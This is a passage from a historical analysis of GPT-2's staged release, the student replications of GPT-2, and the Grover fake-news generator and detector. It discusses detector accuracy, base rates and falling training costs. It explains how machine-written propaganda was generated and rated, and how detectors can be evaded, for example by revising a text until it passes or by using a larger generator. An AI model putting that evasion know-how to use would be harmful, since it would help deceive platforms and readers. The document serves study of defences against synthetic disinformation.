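A detector's accuracy depends partly on how the user samples text from the model. The user can draw from GPT-2's whole vocabulary in proportion to each token's probability, or only from the 40 most likely tokens, a form of top-k sampling. With nucleus sampling, the user draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. Excluding unlikely tokens keeps the text coherent but leaves a statistical trace, because people sometimes use unlikely words.

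The sampling method strongly affected the accuracy of OpenAI's first detector, from May. Its percentage accuracy was in the mid-90s when each token was drawn from the 40 most likely. When tokens were drawn from the whole vocabulary, it ranged from the mid-70s to the high 80s, depending on the size of the model.

The detector that OpenAI published in November was based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. OpenAI fine-tuned it to distinguish the output of the 1.5B version from WebText pages, and it detected about 95% of the model's texts. Text from larger models was harder to detect, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder still as models grew. Training the detector on text from larger models and from several sampling methods improved detection. All the human writing came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, so the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would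 mislabel the work of a schoolchild or someone writing in a second language as machine-generated.

OpenAI did not consider 95% good enough for a detector used by itself. In August it had written that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. This sounds excessive, but it follows from how rare machine-written text was. Suppose a website receives 100,000 articles, of which 1%, or 1,000, are synthetic. Suppose also that the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of article. If *b* is the share of articles that are synthetic and *e* is the error rate, then the share of flagged articles that really are synthetic is

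b(1 − e) / [b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e]

| Error rate | Synthetic articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Share of flagged articles that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 10 | 99% |

On a website where about 1% of articles are synthetic, a detector with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about five human-written articles for every synthetic one it caught. If half the articles were synthetic, 95% of the articles it flagged would be synthetic. A test with equal numbers of human and machine texts therefore makes a detector look much more useful than it would be on an ordinary website.

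The arithmetic also explains why OpenAI wanted to combine detectors with human judgement and with metadata, meaning information about a text such as who posted it and when. If a website first singles out accounts that post hundreds of articles a day, a larger share of the text it checks will be synthetic. Checking many articles by the same author also helps. With an error rate of 5%, the detector would flag about one in 20 articles by a person and about 19 in 20 by a machine, so the two would be easy to tell apart. The errors may cluster, because some people write in a style that the detector mistakes for GPT-2's. Even so, checking many articles probably explains why the Middlebury group found that detectors could give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating text, despite not being very accurate on the group's synthetic propaganda.

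### Whether the full release helped detection

OpenAI wrote in November that it was publishing the 1.5B version to make the model's output easier to detect. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had helped replicate GPT-2, had made a similar argument to MIT Technology Review in August. Cohen said that models like GPT-2 were the best tools available for recognising their own text, and that withholding them slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying.

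Solaiman and colleagues reported figures in 2019 that give this argument only limited support. They trained detectors on the output of one version and tested them on the output of another. On nucleus-sampled text from the full 1.5B version, a detector trained on that version's own output scored 96.0%. A detector trained on output from the 774M version, which had been public since August, scored 95.7%. Training on the full model's output therefore raised the score by 0.3 percentage points for this kind of detector. Researchers did not need the weights for that gain, because they had been able to download half a million of the full model's texts since May.

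Researchers still needed the weights for some detection work. The May collection contained no nucleus-sampled text, and its only fine-tuned examples were product reviews, whereas an adversary could use any sampling setting and write about any subject. Some detection methods also use the model itself to calculate how likely it would have been to produce each word of a suspicious text. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing a detector has a drawback too, because anyone who can download it can keep revising a text until it passes. Cohen's argument supports publishing a fairly large model early much better than it supports publishing the largest one, because by November the 774M version already met most of the researchers' needs.

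### Looking for misuse

Besides commissioning studies, OpenAI watched for misuse of the smaller versions. In August it reported finding no attempts at malicious use but several beneficial uses, such as tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar. In November it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which require huge numbers of messages because very few succeed, but no sign that anyone had written code or instructions for doing so.

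Most of this evidence came from monitoring public online forums. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the people discussing misuse there did not seem to understand machine learning well enough to do much with GPT-2. They attributed the discussion largely to the press coverage in February, and it had died down by May. This is decent evidence about amateurs, because if GPT-2 had let unskilled people do something profitable or disruptive, some of them would probably have boasted about it or asked one another for help.

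Public forums are poor evidence about more capable actors, because governments that run propaganda operations and careful criminal groups do not discuss their tools there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such organisations had the most resources and motivation to misuse the model and were the hardest to observe. Howard had worried most about these actors in February, and had expected them to train their own models. The detection results weaken the evidence further. If platforms had no reliable way to recognise synthetic articles, OpenAI could have missed successful misuse.

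The monitoring also could not cover the 1.5B version, which OpenAI was about to publish. By 5 November, the 774M version had been public for less than three months. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent, but it had learned only that people had not visibly misused two or three weaker versions over a short period.

### The final release and its reception

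OpenAI published the full model partly because its text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's and nobody had found serious misuse. It also accepted that determined groups could build such a model themselves. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had since released even larger models. OpenAI said it had continued the staged release anyway to give the field a test case of the whole process from start to finish.

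Wanting to complete a demonstration gave OpenAI a reason to publish on schedule whatever the studies found. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings might change the plan, but it did not say in advance which findings would. A staged release can only work as a safeguard if some result would stop it. When Middlebury showed that extremists could adapt the model, OpenAI went ahead with the release. That may have been right, since extremists could already adapt the 774M version. OpenAI did use the pauses for real research, which Solaiman later described as work that usually takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

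The obstacle OpenAI had put in imitators' way, the cost of training their own model, was also shrinking quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calculated in January 2026 that the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, from roughly $43,000 to $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Press reaction in November was fairly calm. The Independent's *AI deemed ‘too dangerous to release’ makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019) repeated the phrase from the February headlines and emphasised Middlebury's synthetic propaganda. Gizmodo tried the full model, which anyone could now use on a website called Talk to Transformer, and thought it hard to call particularly dangerous in its current form. But Gizmodo did get it to write an "eerily good" fake letter about net neutrality from the American telecoms regulator. Zelikman had expected language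 models to produce fake public comments on the same subject.

In August, MIT Technology Review had asked several specialists about the 774M release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, did not think the staged release had been particularly useful in this case, "because the work is very easily replicable". But Huyen thought it might set a precedent, since other developers would now see it as an option. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the attempt to design a careful process but questioned whether it had needed so much fanfare. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release a useful experiment that had revealed many subtle difficulties in deciding when and how to publish risky research.

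Jack Clark told the magazine that researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work in AI, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Such an example is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. Huyen suggested it might become a precedent, but that depends on what other developers do when they have a similar model.

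## Students rebuild GPT-2 and reach opposite decisions

OpenAI's staged release could keep a model like the full GPT-2 from the public only until someone else published one. In 2019, students in two places trained their own versions with 1.5 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he would publish his model, then decided a week later not to. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs in August, almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original.

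### Leahy's copy

Leahy, who later helped found the research group EleutherAI, studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he wrote that he had never worked with transformers, the type of network used for GPT-2, or with TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. He put about 200 hours into the project, mostly in April and May, and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on gathering text, testing the code and running experiments.

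Google gave him free computing through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. The first machines he received had too little memory for a model of this size, and he told Shevlane that he had basically given up. Then Google's staff asked him for feedback on the service and whether he was writing about his work. He replied that he had been trying to build GPT-2 but would need a whole "pod", a large cluster of TPUs, and they offered him one. He trained the model for about a week on the pod, which he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's cluster. He estimated that the computing was worth $43,000.

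Leahy estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed. It defined the model's structure, and he wrote the part that read in the text and ran the training. He had to guess several settings that OpenAI had not disclosed, such as how quickly the training program should change the parameters at each stage. He also used a training algorithm that needed less memory than the one he thought OpenAI had used, which he could not fit on his machines.

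### Why he planned to publish

On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced the replication in a long essay and said he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already put his code online, along with a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355M version. That model was the largest of the GPT-2 type that anyone could download at the time.

In the essay he argued that text generators like this one might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He did not think automatic detectors solved the problem, because people who rely on one are only trusting a machine instead of their own judgement. His argument resembled Hugh Zhang's in February that deception loses much of its power once people know about it.

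Leahy also told Shevlane about less high-minded motives. He distrusted authority and had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He thought that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem magical and scary, and that this put off established researchers but made copying it more attractive to someone like him, who considered himself a hacker. Jack Clark later suspected that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it. Leahy's account is direct evidence for that, but it is only one person's account, and the free computing also mattered to him.

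### How he changed his mind

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he posted the essay, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had published, including Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. The call improved Leahy's opinion of OpenAI and made him somewhat more worried about the harm, but he still leaned towards publishing.

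Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris said that he did not expect the model to do much damage. He was more concerned that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and he thought researchers needed to make a habit of caution before then. If a developer who hesitates gets only ridicule, or sees a rival publish the same thing first, other developers learn to hurry. He saw OpenAI's staged release as an early step towards a better habit, and thought Leahy was about to undermine it.

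This convinced Leahy immediately. He told Shevlane that he did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm of holding back. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and thought he had been part of the problem. On 13 June he announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had written a week earlier.

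The people who knew most about GPT-2's dangers had therefore failed to persuade Leahy, while an outsider who played those dangers down succeeded. This supports the view Lowe and Zelikman expressed in February that the best reason for withholding GPT-2 was practice. But Leahy was unusually receptive. He already admired MIRI, had publicly asked for objections, and had allowed more than three weeks for them. His impression was that most people who replied to the essay wanted him to publish.

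### A weaker model than he had thought

On the same day, Leahy published a correction, *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019). He had made several beginner's mistakes in measuring his model, such as letting training text into the test material, and had generated his published samples with a version that was only about half trained. OpenAI helped him evaluate the model properly. The scores below are perplexities, so lower is better.

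| Test | GPT-2 (1.5B) | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model scored worse on LAMBADA than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had broken. He doubted that its text was even as dangerous as that of the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February.

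Leahy therefore gave up less than it had seemed by withholding his model, because few people would have had much use for it. He still had reasons to hold it back, since somebody might save computing time by using it as the starting point for a better one, and publishing it would have undermined what he had just argued. He gave up more by not making a second attempt. He believed that he had found his mistakes and could easily fix them, and he admitted that he was very tempted to try. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake-news generator Grover at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right. Zellers thought that another month and more money for data would have produced a much better model.

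His failure is also evidence that the model was hard to copy. Leahy had OpenAI's code for the model and, by his account, at least as much hardware, but his version was far worse. He blamed differences in his training setup and settings, some of which he had to guess.

### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen had better starting material. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how they adapted the training code for Grover, which Zellers's team had published in May. They changed the model's prediction task to match GPT-2's and kept Grover's settings almost unchanged, because those settings already worked for a model of this size on a similar amount of text.

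They also had to rebuild WebText, which OpenAI had withheld. Like OpenAI, they collected pages that Reddit users had recommended, excluding Wikipedia. They extracted the text and kept only the English pages. To remove near-duplicates, they broke each document into short sequences and discarded documents that were more than 50% similar to another. They also dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens, because these tended to be incoherent. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's.

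On 22 August they published the model, and they released the dataset as OpenWebText. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane found the figures generally slightly worse than those of the full GPT-2 but better than those of the 774M version, which OpenAI had published on 20 August. The sample in their post has familiar weaknesses, beginning as a tirade against recycling and ending with an invitation to join a recycling network.

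Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to copy without specialist knowledge. If two master's students with no experience of language modelling could copy it, many other people could too. They also thought publishing their model would help with detection, as Cohen argued elsewhere, and called publication a reasonable first step towards countering abuse.

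They put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 in rented computing. Their post originally said $500,000, the value of all the computing they had used, but they removed that figure after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the $500,000 had been wasted. The students had trained ten models, changing the dataset or another detail each time, and the first turned out to be the best. He thought a frugal person willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000.

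Google paid for this project too. The students' application through the programme's website failed, but they found someone at Brown who knew its head. According to Gokaslan, this person was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy's essay had attracted too much attention. Gokaslan thought Google wanted more published research that depended on TPUs, since at first it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on them than on rival hardware. In their post, the students thanked Google and said its support did not mean it endorsed their views.

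The AI vulnerability database AVID (2023) lists the case as proof that someone with bad intentions, enough skill and enough computing power could have copied GPT-2 before defenders were ready. That is true, but the students' lack of experience makes copying look easier than it was. They relied on another team's tested code and on a sponsor who could cover nine unnecessary training runs. A criminal group would have had the same code but would probably have had to pay for its own mistakes, which a government could easily have afforded.

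The dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

### What OpenAI knew about other copies

On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it did not name them or describe how good their models were. It added that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. There were probably more groups than OpenAI knew of, since a company that was secretive about its work or hostile to OpenAI's policy had little reason to get in touch.

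OpenAI explained in a footnote that such conversations were difficult because they required people to talk candidly about proprietary systems, it was unclear whom to approach in each organisation, and no procedure existed for discussing unreleased research. Before the February announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it had also been largely unable to find out how far other groups' replications had got. It had to decide how long to withhold the model without that information.

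OpenAI also missed a chance to learn of the Brown students' plans. The students emailed the GPT-2 researchers several times with technical questions and got no answer. They did not contact OpenAI's policy staff before publishing, and Shevlane describes no attempt by OpenAI to dissuade them. Leahy, who had announced his plans publicly, got a call within a day. A similar call might not have changed the students' minds, since they disagreed with the policy itself, but OpenAI would have known about their release in advance. By November OpenAI was in contact with all three, and it thanked them for comments on drafts of its report.

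### What the delay bought

Gokaslan and Cohen released the first public equivalent of the full GPT-2 model 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published the original after 264 days, so the equivalent shortened the delay by 75 days, or more than a quarter.

Shevlane puts the delay at four to seven months. The lower figure presumably reflects Grover, because researchers could get its largest version by email from late May. For a while, anyone could also use a full-size Grover on a public website. In *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector* (2019), the blogger Jonathan Fly compared this to a back door to the full-size GPT-2. But the website did not give visitors the weights, and Grover's developers temporarily replaced the model with a smaller one while Fly was testing it.

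The 75 days probably mattered less than it might seem, because OpenAI had released the 774M version two days before OpenGPT-2 appeared, and readers in the Cornell survey that October found articles by the 774M and 1.5B versions about equally credible. For somebody who wanted to write fake news, the students' model was a small improvement on what OpenAI had just published. The survey was meant to inform OpenAI's decision about the full model, but OpenGPT-2, a near-equivalent, had been public for almost eight weeks when the survey began.

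### The falling price

Andrej Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, estimates that OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000, assuming 32 TPUs running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The cost of training comparable models has since fallen substantially.

In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced the full 1,558M-parameter version of GPT-2 for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In October 2025 he released nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot from scratch. Willison (2025) reported that 12 hours of training with it, at about $24 an hour, produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026 Karpathy needed about three hours to beat the full GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests.

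| Date | Model | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 1.5B | 32 TPUs, 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 1.5B | One training run on Google's TPUs | about $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Reproduction of GPT-2, 1.5B | 8 Nvidia H100 processors, 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Nanochat model slightly better than GPT-2 | 8 H100s, 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | Nanochat model with a higher test score than the 1.5B version | 8 H100s, 3 hours | about $73 |

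The 2024 run rebuilt a model of the same size for about 1/64 of the 2019 cost. The two later runs only had to match or beat GPT-2's performance, so the 600-fold drop since 2019 is in the cost of reaching that performance. None of these figures includes failed attempts, which made up most of the Brown students' bill. Karpathy published detailed instructions with the 2024 reproduction, so a beginner would now spend much less on failed attempts.

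The much lower price that also circulates is for training the 124M version of GPT-2, not the full model. In May 2024 Willison (2024) reported that Karpathy's code could train the 124M version in 90 minutes for $20. A few days later Willison wrote that about $20 would pay for a "GPT-2 class" model. OpenAI published the 124M version on the first day, so its price is irrelevant to how long anyone could have kept the full model from spreading.

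### Whether withholding was pointless

Withholding GPT-2 delayed the publication of a full-size model, although MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that some researchers thought the successful replications had made OpenAI's policy moot. They were right that others could build the model, and one team did publish a near-equivalent. But at least six groups had replicated GPT-2 by 20 August, and none had published a full-size version. Such a model stayed off the internet for half a year because groups that could build one were unwilling to publish it.

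Deliberate restraint was much rarer than the number of groups that didn't publish suggests. Only Leahy is known to have reversed a public decision to publish because of an argument about norms. The groups that spoke privately to OpenAI may have agreed with its policy, or they may have wanted to avoid bad publicity or keep a commercial asset to themselves. Not publishing had the same effect whatever the reason, but a group with purely commercial motives would publish as soon as that became more profitable.

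The arrangement was fragile because it needed everybody's cooperation. If *n* groups can build a model and each has an independent probability *p* of publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If six groups decide independently and each has a 10% chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is 47%. With 60 equally cautious groups, it is 99.8%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the group least worried about the harm ends up deciding for everyone. As the price of training falls, more groups can afford to build the model, so a delay that requires all of them to hold back becomes less likely to last.

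The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, which they did not. Gokaslan and colleagues said they published their replication partly because it was "not unique". If every group reasons this way, somebody will certainly publish, and each can point to the others as its excuse. The prediction that someone else will release the model comes true partly because people act on it. Leahy could have made the same excuse in June, when he thought he had a full-strength copy and most of his readers were urging him to publish.

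The argument also omits how much the copiers depended on help. Leahy had given up until Google offered him a larger cluster, and Google also paid for the Brown project. Shevlane found that every GPT-2 replication he examined in detail had used Google's cloud service. If Google had refused to support copies of a model that another laboratory was withholding, it would probably have delayed both student projects. It would probably not have stopped such projects for good, since by Gokaslan's estimate a patient person could train the model for under $10,000.

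The senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the company's decision to release the full version in November.

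## Grover and the companies that held models back in 2019

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that developers could coordinate on how to release language models, though with difficulty. It named two groups that it thought had explicitly adopted a staged release like its own: Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that had built Grover, a generator of fake news. AI21 Labs and Salesforce also announced text generators that August and September, and both gave reasons for what they published.

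The Grover team held back its largest model for a few months, but it also argued that researchers should have access to strong generators. It had measured the danger in far more detail than OpenAI had in February.

### Writing a whole article to order

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues set out to study machine-written propaganda before it became common. They used threat modelling, a practice from computer security in which defenders work out what an attacker could do and often build the attack themselves to test their defences.

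They thought GPT-2 was a clumsy tool for such an attacker. Its user types an opening and hopes that the model continues in the right direction, whereas a propagandist wants a complete article that makes a particular claim and seems to come from a particular newspaper. They therefore treated an article as five fields and trained Grover to model them together:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

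The domain is the web address of the news source, which largely determines the style. A model that always learned the fields in this order could not easily write a headline for a finished article, but five fields have 5! = 120 possible orders. Instead of teaching them all, the training program split each article's fields at random into two groups, sorted each group into the standard order, and had the model predict one group followed by the other. There are only 2⁵ = 32 such splits. The program also left out each field 10% of the time, and everything but the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could work from incomplete details.

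A user might produce an article by entering the *New York Times* as the source, a date, and a headline linking vaccines to autism. The program adds a marker that opens the body, and Grover generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes it. The user can then have Grover generate an author in the same way, and then replace the headline with one that better suits the text. In Cornell's first survey, by contrast, GPT-2 had continued two paragraphs by a real journalist.

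Grover has the same design as GPT-2 and came in three of its sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it on 120 GB of news published between December 2016 and March 2019 by the 5,000 sites that Google News indexed, and tested it on articles from April 2019. The two smaller versions had perplexities on these articles more than five points lower than GPT-2 models of the same size, probably because much of GPT-2's training text was not news. The largest had a perplexity of 8.7 when given the headline and other details. The paper's samples include a column in the style of the economist Paul Krugman and a review of the sixth *Sharknado* film in the style of a *Los Angeles Times* critic.

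### What readers made of the articles

The researchers recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: news from outlets such as Reuters and the *Guardian*, propaganda from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, and Grover's versions of both. Three people rated each article from 1 to 3 for its style, whether it made sense, and whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source.

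Readers rated real news above Grover's imitations of it, but they rated Grover's propaganda above propaganda written by people. Grover's propaganda averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human-written articles, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). A score of 2 meant that an article seemed a bit fishy, and 3 meant that it could have come from a source the reader would trust, so both averages were closer to "fishy".

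Zellers and colleagues called this rewriting, but Grover saw only the headline and the other details, not the original text, so it kept the general claim and made up everything else. In one example, they asked for a Huffington Post version of a Natural News article against fluoride in drinking water, which readers had given 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover produced a calmer headline and a series of invented studies. The researchers acknowledged that their question about trustworthiness mostly measured style, and the style of a site like Infowars is easy to improve on. The result suggests that Grover could make crude propaganda sound like ordinary journalism, but it does not show that readers believed the claims.

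The readers were also forgiving. Grover's version of a *Guardian* story about Theresa May's planned festival of Britain has a Conservative MP congratulating her on "the ethnic profiling of Remainers", and describes a speech by one of her own ministers as a Labour ploy. Readers still gave the article full marks for style and for making sense. Cornell's readers overlooked similar blunders in GPT-2's articles.

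In August, OpenAI cited the propaganda result as one of the findings that made it more cautious about releasing models. The Grover team had used the same result to argue for releasing Grover. It thought good detectors were urgently needed because fakes could be convincing, and that Grover was the best one available.

### Which detectors caught it

To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a marker at the end of each article and trained the model to classify the text as written by a human or a machine. They did the same with GPT-2 and BERT, and also tested FastText, a much simpler program that uses short sequences of words. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The figures below give the percentage of test articles that each detector classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

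| Detector | Parameters | Text from 1.5B Grover | Text from 355M Grover | Text from 124M Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 92.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355M | 80.8% | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 73.1% | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Grover | 124M | 70.1% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 66.2% | 71.9% | 83.5% |
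| FastText | 11M | 63.8% | 65.6% | 69.7% |

Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that this showed how important it was to release strong generators. On text from the largest Grover, the 1.5B Grover detector was right 92.0% of the time and BERT-Large 73.1%. But much of that gap comes from size. The 355M Grover, about as big as BERT-Large, scored 80.8%, so switching from BERT to Grover gained 7.7 percentage points and moving up to the 1.5B Grover gained another 11.2. The team tested no other detector with 1.5 billion parameters, so these figures don't show how well a BERT of that size would have done.

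The ability to generate text did not by itself make a model a good detector. The 355M GPT-2 has the same design as the Grover of that size, yet it did worse than BERT-Large on the text that was hardest to detect. The researchers had given BERT, but not GPT-2, extra training on news, so familiarity with news may explain part of Grover's lead.

The 1.5B detector also had the advantage of starting from an earlier copy of the generator, saved after 700,000 of its 800,000 training steps. The researchers thought this was why it did so well. A language model learns only from human writing, so when it continues its own output, small oddities build up and the text drifts away from normal English. Nucleus sampling reduces this drift by excluding unlikely tokens, but their absence can be detected. For example, a generator might pick only from the tokens that make up the top 96% of the probability. A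 person whose words followed the model's probabilities exactly would stay within that set for 100 tokens in a row only about 1.7% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰), while the generator always would. To detect the missing tokens, a detector has to estimate which ones the generator gave a low probability, and a near-copy of the generator makes almost the same estimates.

If that explanation is right, the finding applies mainly to attackers who use Grover or something very similar. The team reported that a Grover detector recognised 96% of the news written by the full GPT-2, so some of its ability carried over to another model of the same size. The team also trained the detector on only a few dozen to a few hundred examples from the 1.5B generator. With those examples alone, it did hardly better than guessing, but when the researchers added text from the 355M version, accuracy rose to around 78%. Text from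 a small public model therefore helped to detect text from a larger one, which is an argument for releasing the smaller versions first.

Even 92% accuracy is low for everyday use. On a website where 1% of articles are machine-written, only about one in ten flagged articles would actually be machine-written. Zellers and colleagues suggested that platforms scan news articles as YouTube scans videos for pornography, but wanted people to check the results because the scan could flag real news.

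### Zellers's three reasons

In July 2019, Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, defended the release in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. He argued that the model was not yet very dangerous, that others could easily build one, and that research on defences depended on having it.

Zellers wrote that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could produce news of human quality. News articles run to several paragraphs and draw on a lot of knowledge about the world, so people and programs have many chances to spot a mistake. Propaganda also has to stay on message, and although Grover was easier to steer than GPT-2, directing it would still take an attacker a great deal of human labour. Zellers concluded that existing generators were not good enough to do significant damage. The Grover paper had sounded more alarmed, calling the threats "real and dangerous" and stressing that readers trusted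 Grover's propaganda more than propaganda written by people. Both assessments can be true of a technology that is improving fast.

His second reason was cost. The essay gives the price of training the largest Grover as $35,000, while the paper gives it as $25,000. The paper's figure covers two weeks on 256 cores of Google's chips at $0.30 per core per hour, which comes to about $25,800. The paper also lists $10,000 for extracting the news articles from Common Crawl, so the essay's figure probably includes both. A government or a well-funded propaganda group could afford either sum. Zellers expected a serious adversary to ignore Grover and train a much larger model.

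The detection results weaken the claim that Grover was the best defence. Its 92% accuracy assumes that the attacker uses Grover itself, in a version no bigger than the detector. Accuracy fell to 80.8% when the generator was about four times the size of the detector, and to 70.1% when it was about twelve times the size. Publishing Grover would therefore help most against people who downloaded it, and less against the well-funded groups that worried Zellers. He answered that the field needed fundamental research before such groups arrived, and that researchers could not do it without a strong model to study.

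He considered a compromise in which researchers could query Grover through an interactive service without receiving the weights, but thought it would probably either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. Researchers who wanted to turn Grover into a detector, as his own team had done, needed the weights because they had to train the model further.

Outside groups used Grover to detect machine-generated text. According to Solaiman and colleagues, a team led by David Adelani used it to identify, with 97% accuracy, fake Amazon reviews generated by a fine-tuned version of the smallest GPT-2. When the Middlebury researchers tried it on the output of GPT-2 models fine-tuned on extremist texts, Grover detected only a small percentage of that output, though it rarely misclassified human writing as machine-generated.

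### Vetting, and the end of vetting

When the team released Grover in June, it put the code and the two smaller versions online for anyone. Researchers who wanted the 1.5B version had to apply, and the team checked the information each applicant gave. By July it had shared the weights with more than 30 research teams.

Zellers wrote in The Gradient that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement, and the Grover paper credits OpenAI's policy with drawing attention to machine-written disinformation. But he criticised OpenAI for showing journalists its most capable model while giving researchers who worked on defences only a "watered-down" one. His essay describes GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", putting the phrase from the February headlines in quotation marks.

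The Grover team copied only part of what OpenAI did. It published two sizes of its model at once and restricted the third, without pausing to study one version before releasing the next. This approach was closer to OpenAI's research partnerships, but the terms were easier. OpenAI had four named partners, and its template agreement required them to report progress every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission. The agreement also let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds. The Grover team used an application form and reached 30 teams in about a month, at least seven times as many as OpenAI's partnerships. This gave it much less control, since any of those teams could have passed the file on.

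Zellers was not satisfied with the form. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and he wrote that the team had made up the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group might release a larger generator the next day and choose different rules. He wanted the field to agree on norms that favoured reproducible research and discouraged publishing an attack without a defence. His rough idea was that researchers could study the code and a small version of a model, and reviewers could then vote on whether to publish the full weights. This would have suited university researchers, who need reviewers' approval anyway, but it would have had less influence on a company content to publish on its own website.

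On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download the 1.5B version without filling in a form, but it still required an application for the collection of news articles. It said that several months had passed since the paper and that other developers had published large language models since then, so it saw little harm in a full release. It also thought the model was of little use to anyone outside research, because it was expensive to run and a demonstration was already available online.

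The restriction lasted less than four months. The Grover team had partly followed OpenAI's example, but it lifted its restriction seven weeks before OpenAI published the full GPT-2. Its reasoning for doing so was partly circular. The team had withheld the weights of its largest model as a precaution but published its training code, which the Brown University students adapted to build OpenGPT-2. That was presumably one of the large models that made it seem pointless to keep restricting Grover. The public code therefore helped others undo both Grover's restriction and OpenAI's.

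### OpenAI's reply

Solaiman and colleagues answered the Grover team in OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2. They agreed that publishing a generator helped with defence, but pointed out that it also enabled misuse and that no defence was impenetrable. Platforms would have to choose between missing more machine-written articles and wrongly flagging more human ones, and the right balance depended on the platform. They also thought the two models carried different risks, because Grover wrote believable news more reliably, while GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse for other purposes.

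OpenAI's results also partly contradicted Grover's. When OpenAI trained detectors to recognise GPT-2's text, those based on RoBERTa, which like BERT was not designed for writing, consistently did better than those based on a GPT-2 of the same size. The larger of its two RoBERTa detectors recognised the full GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, although it has 356 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the full GPT-2.

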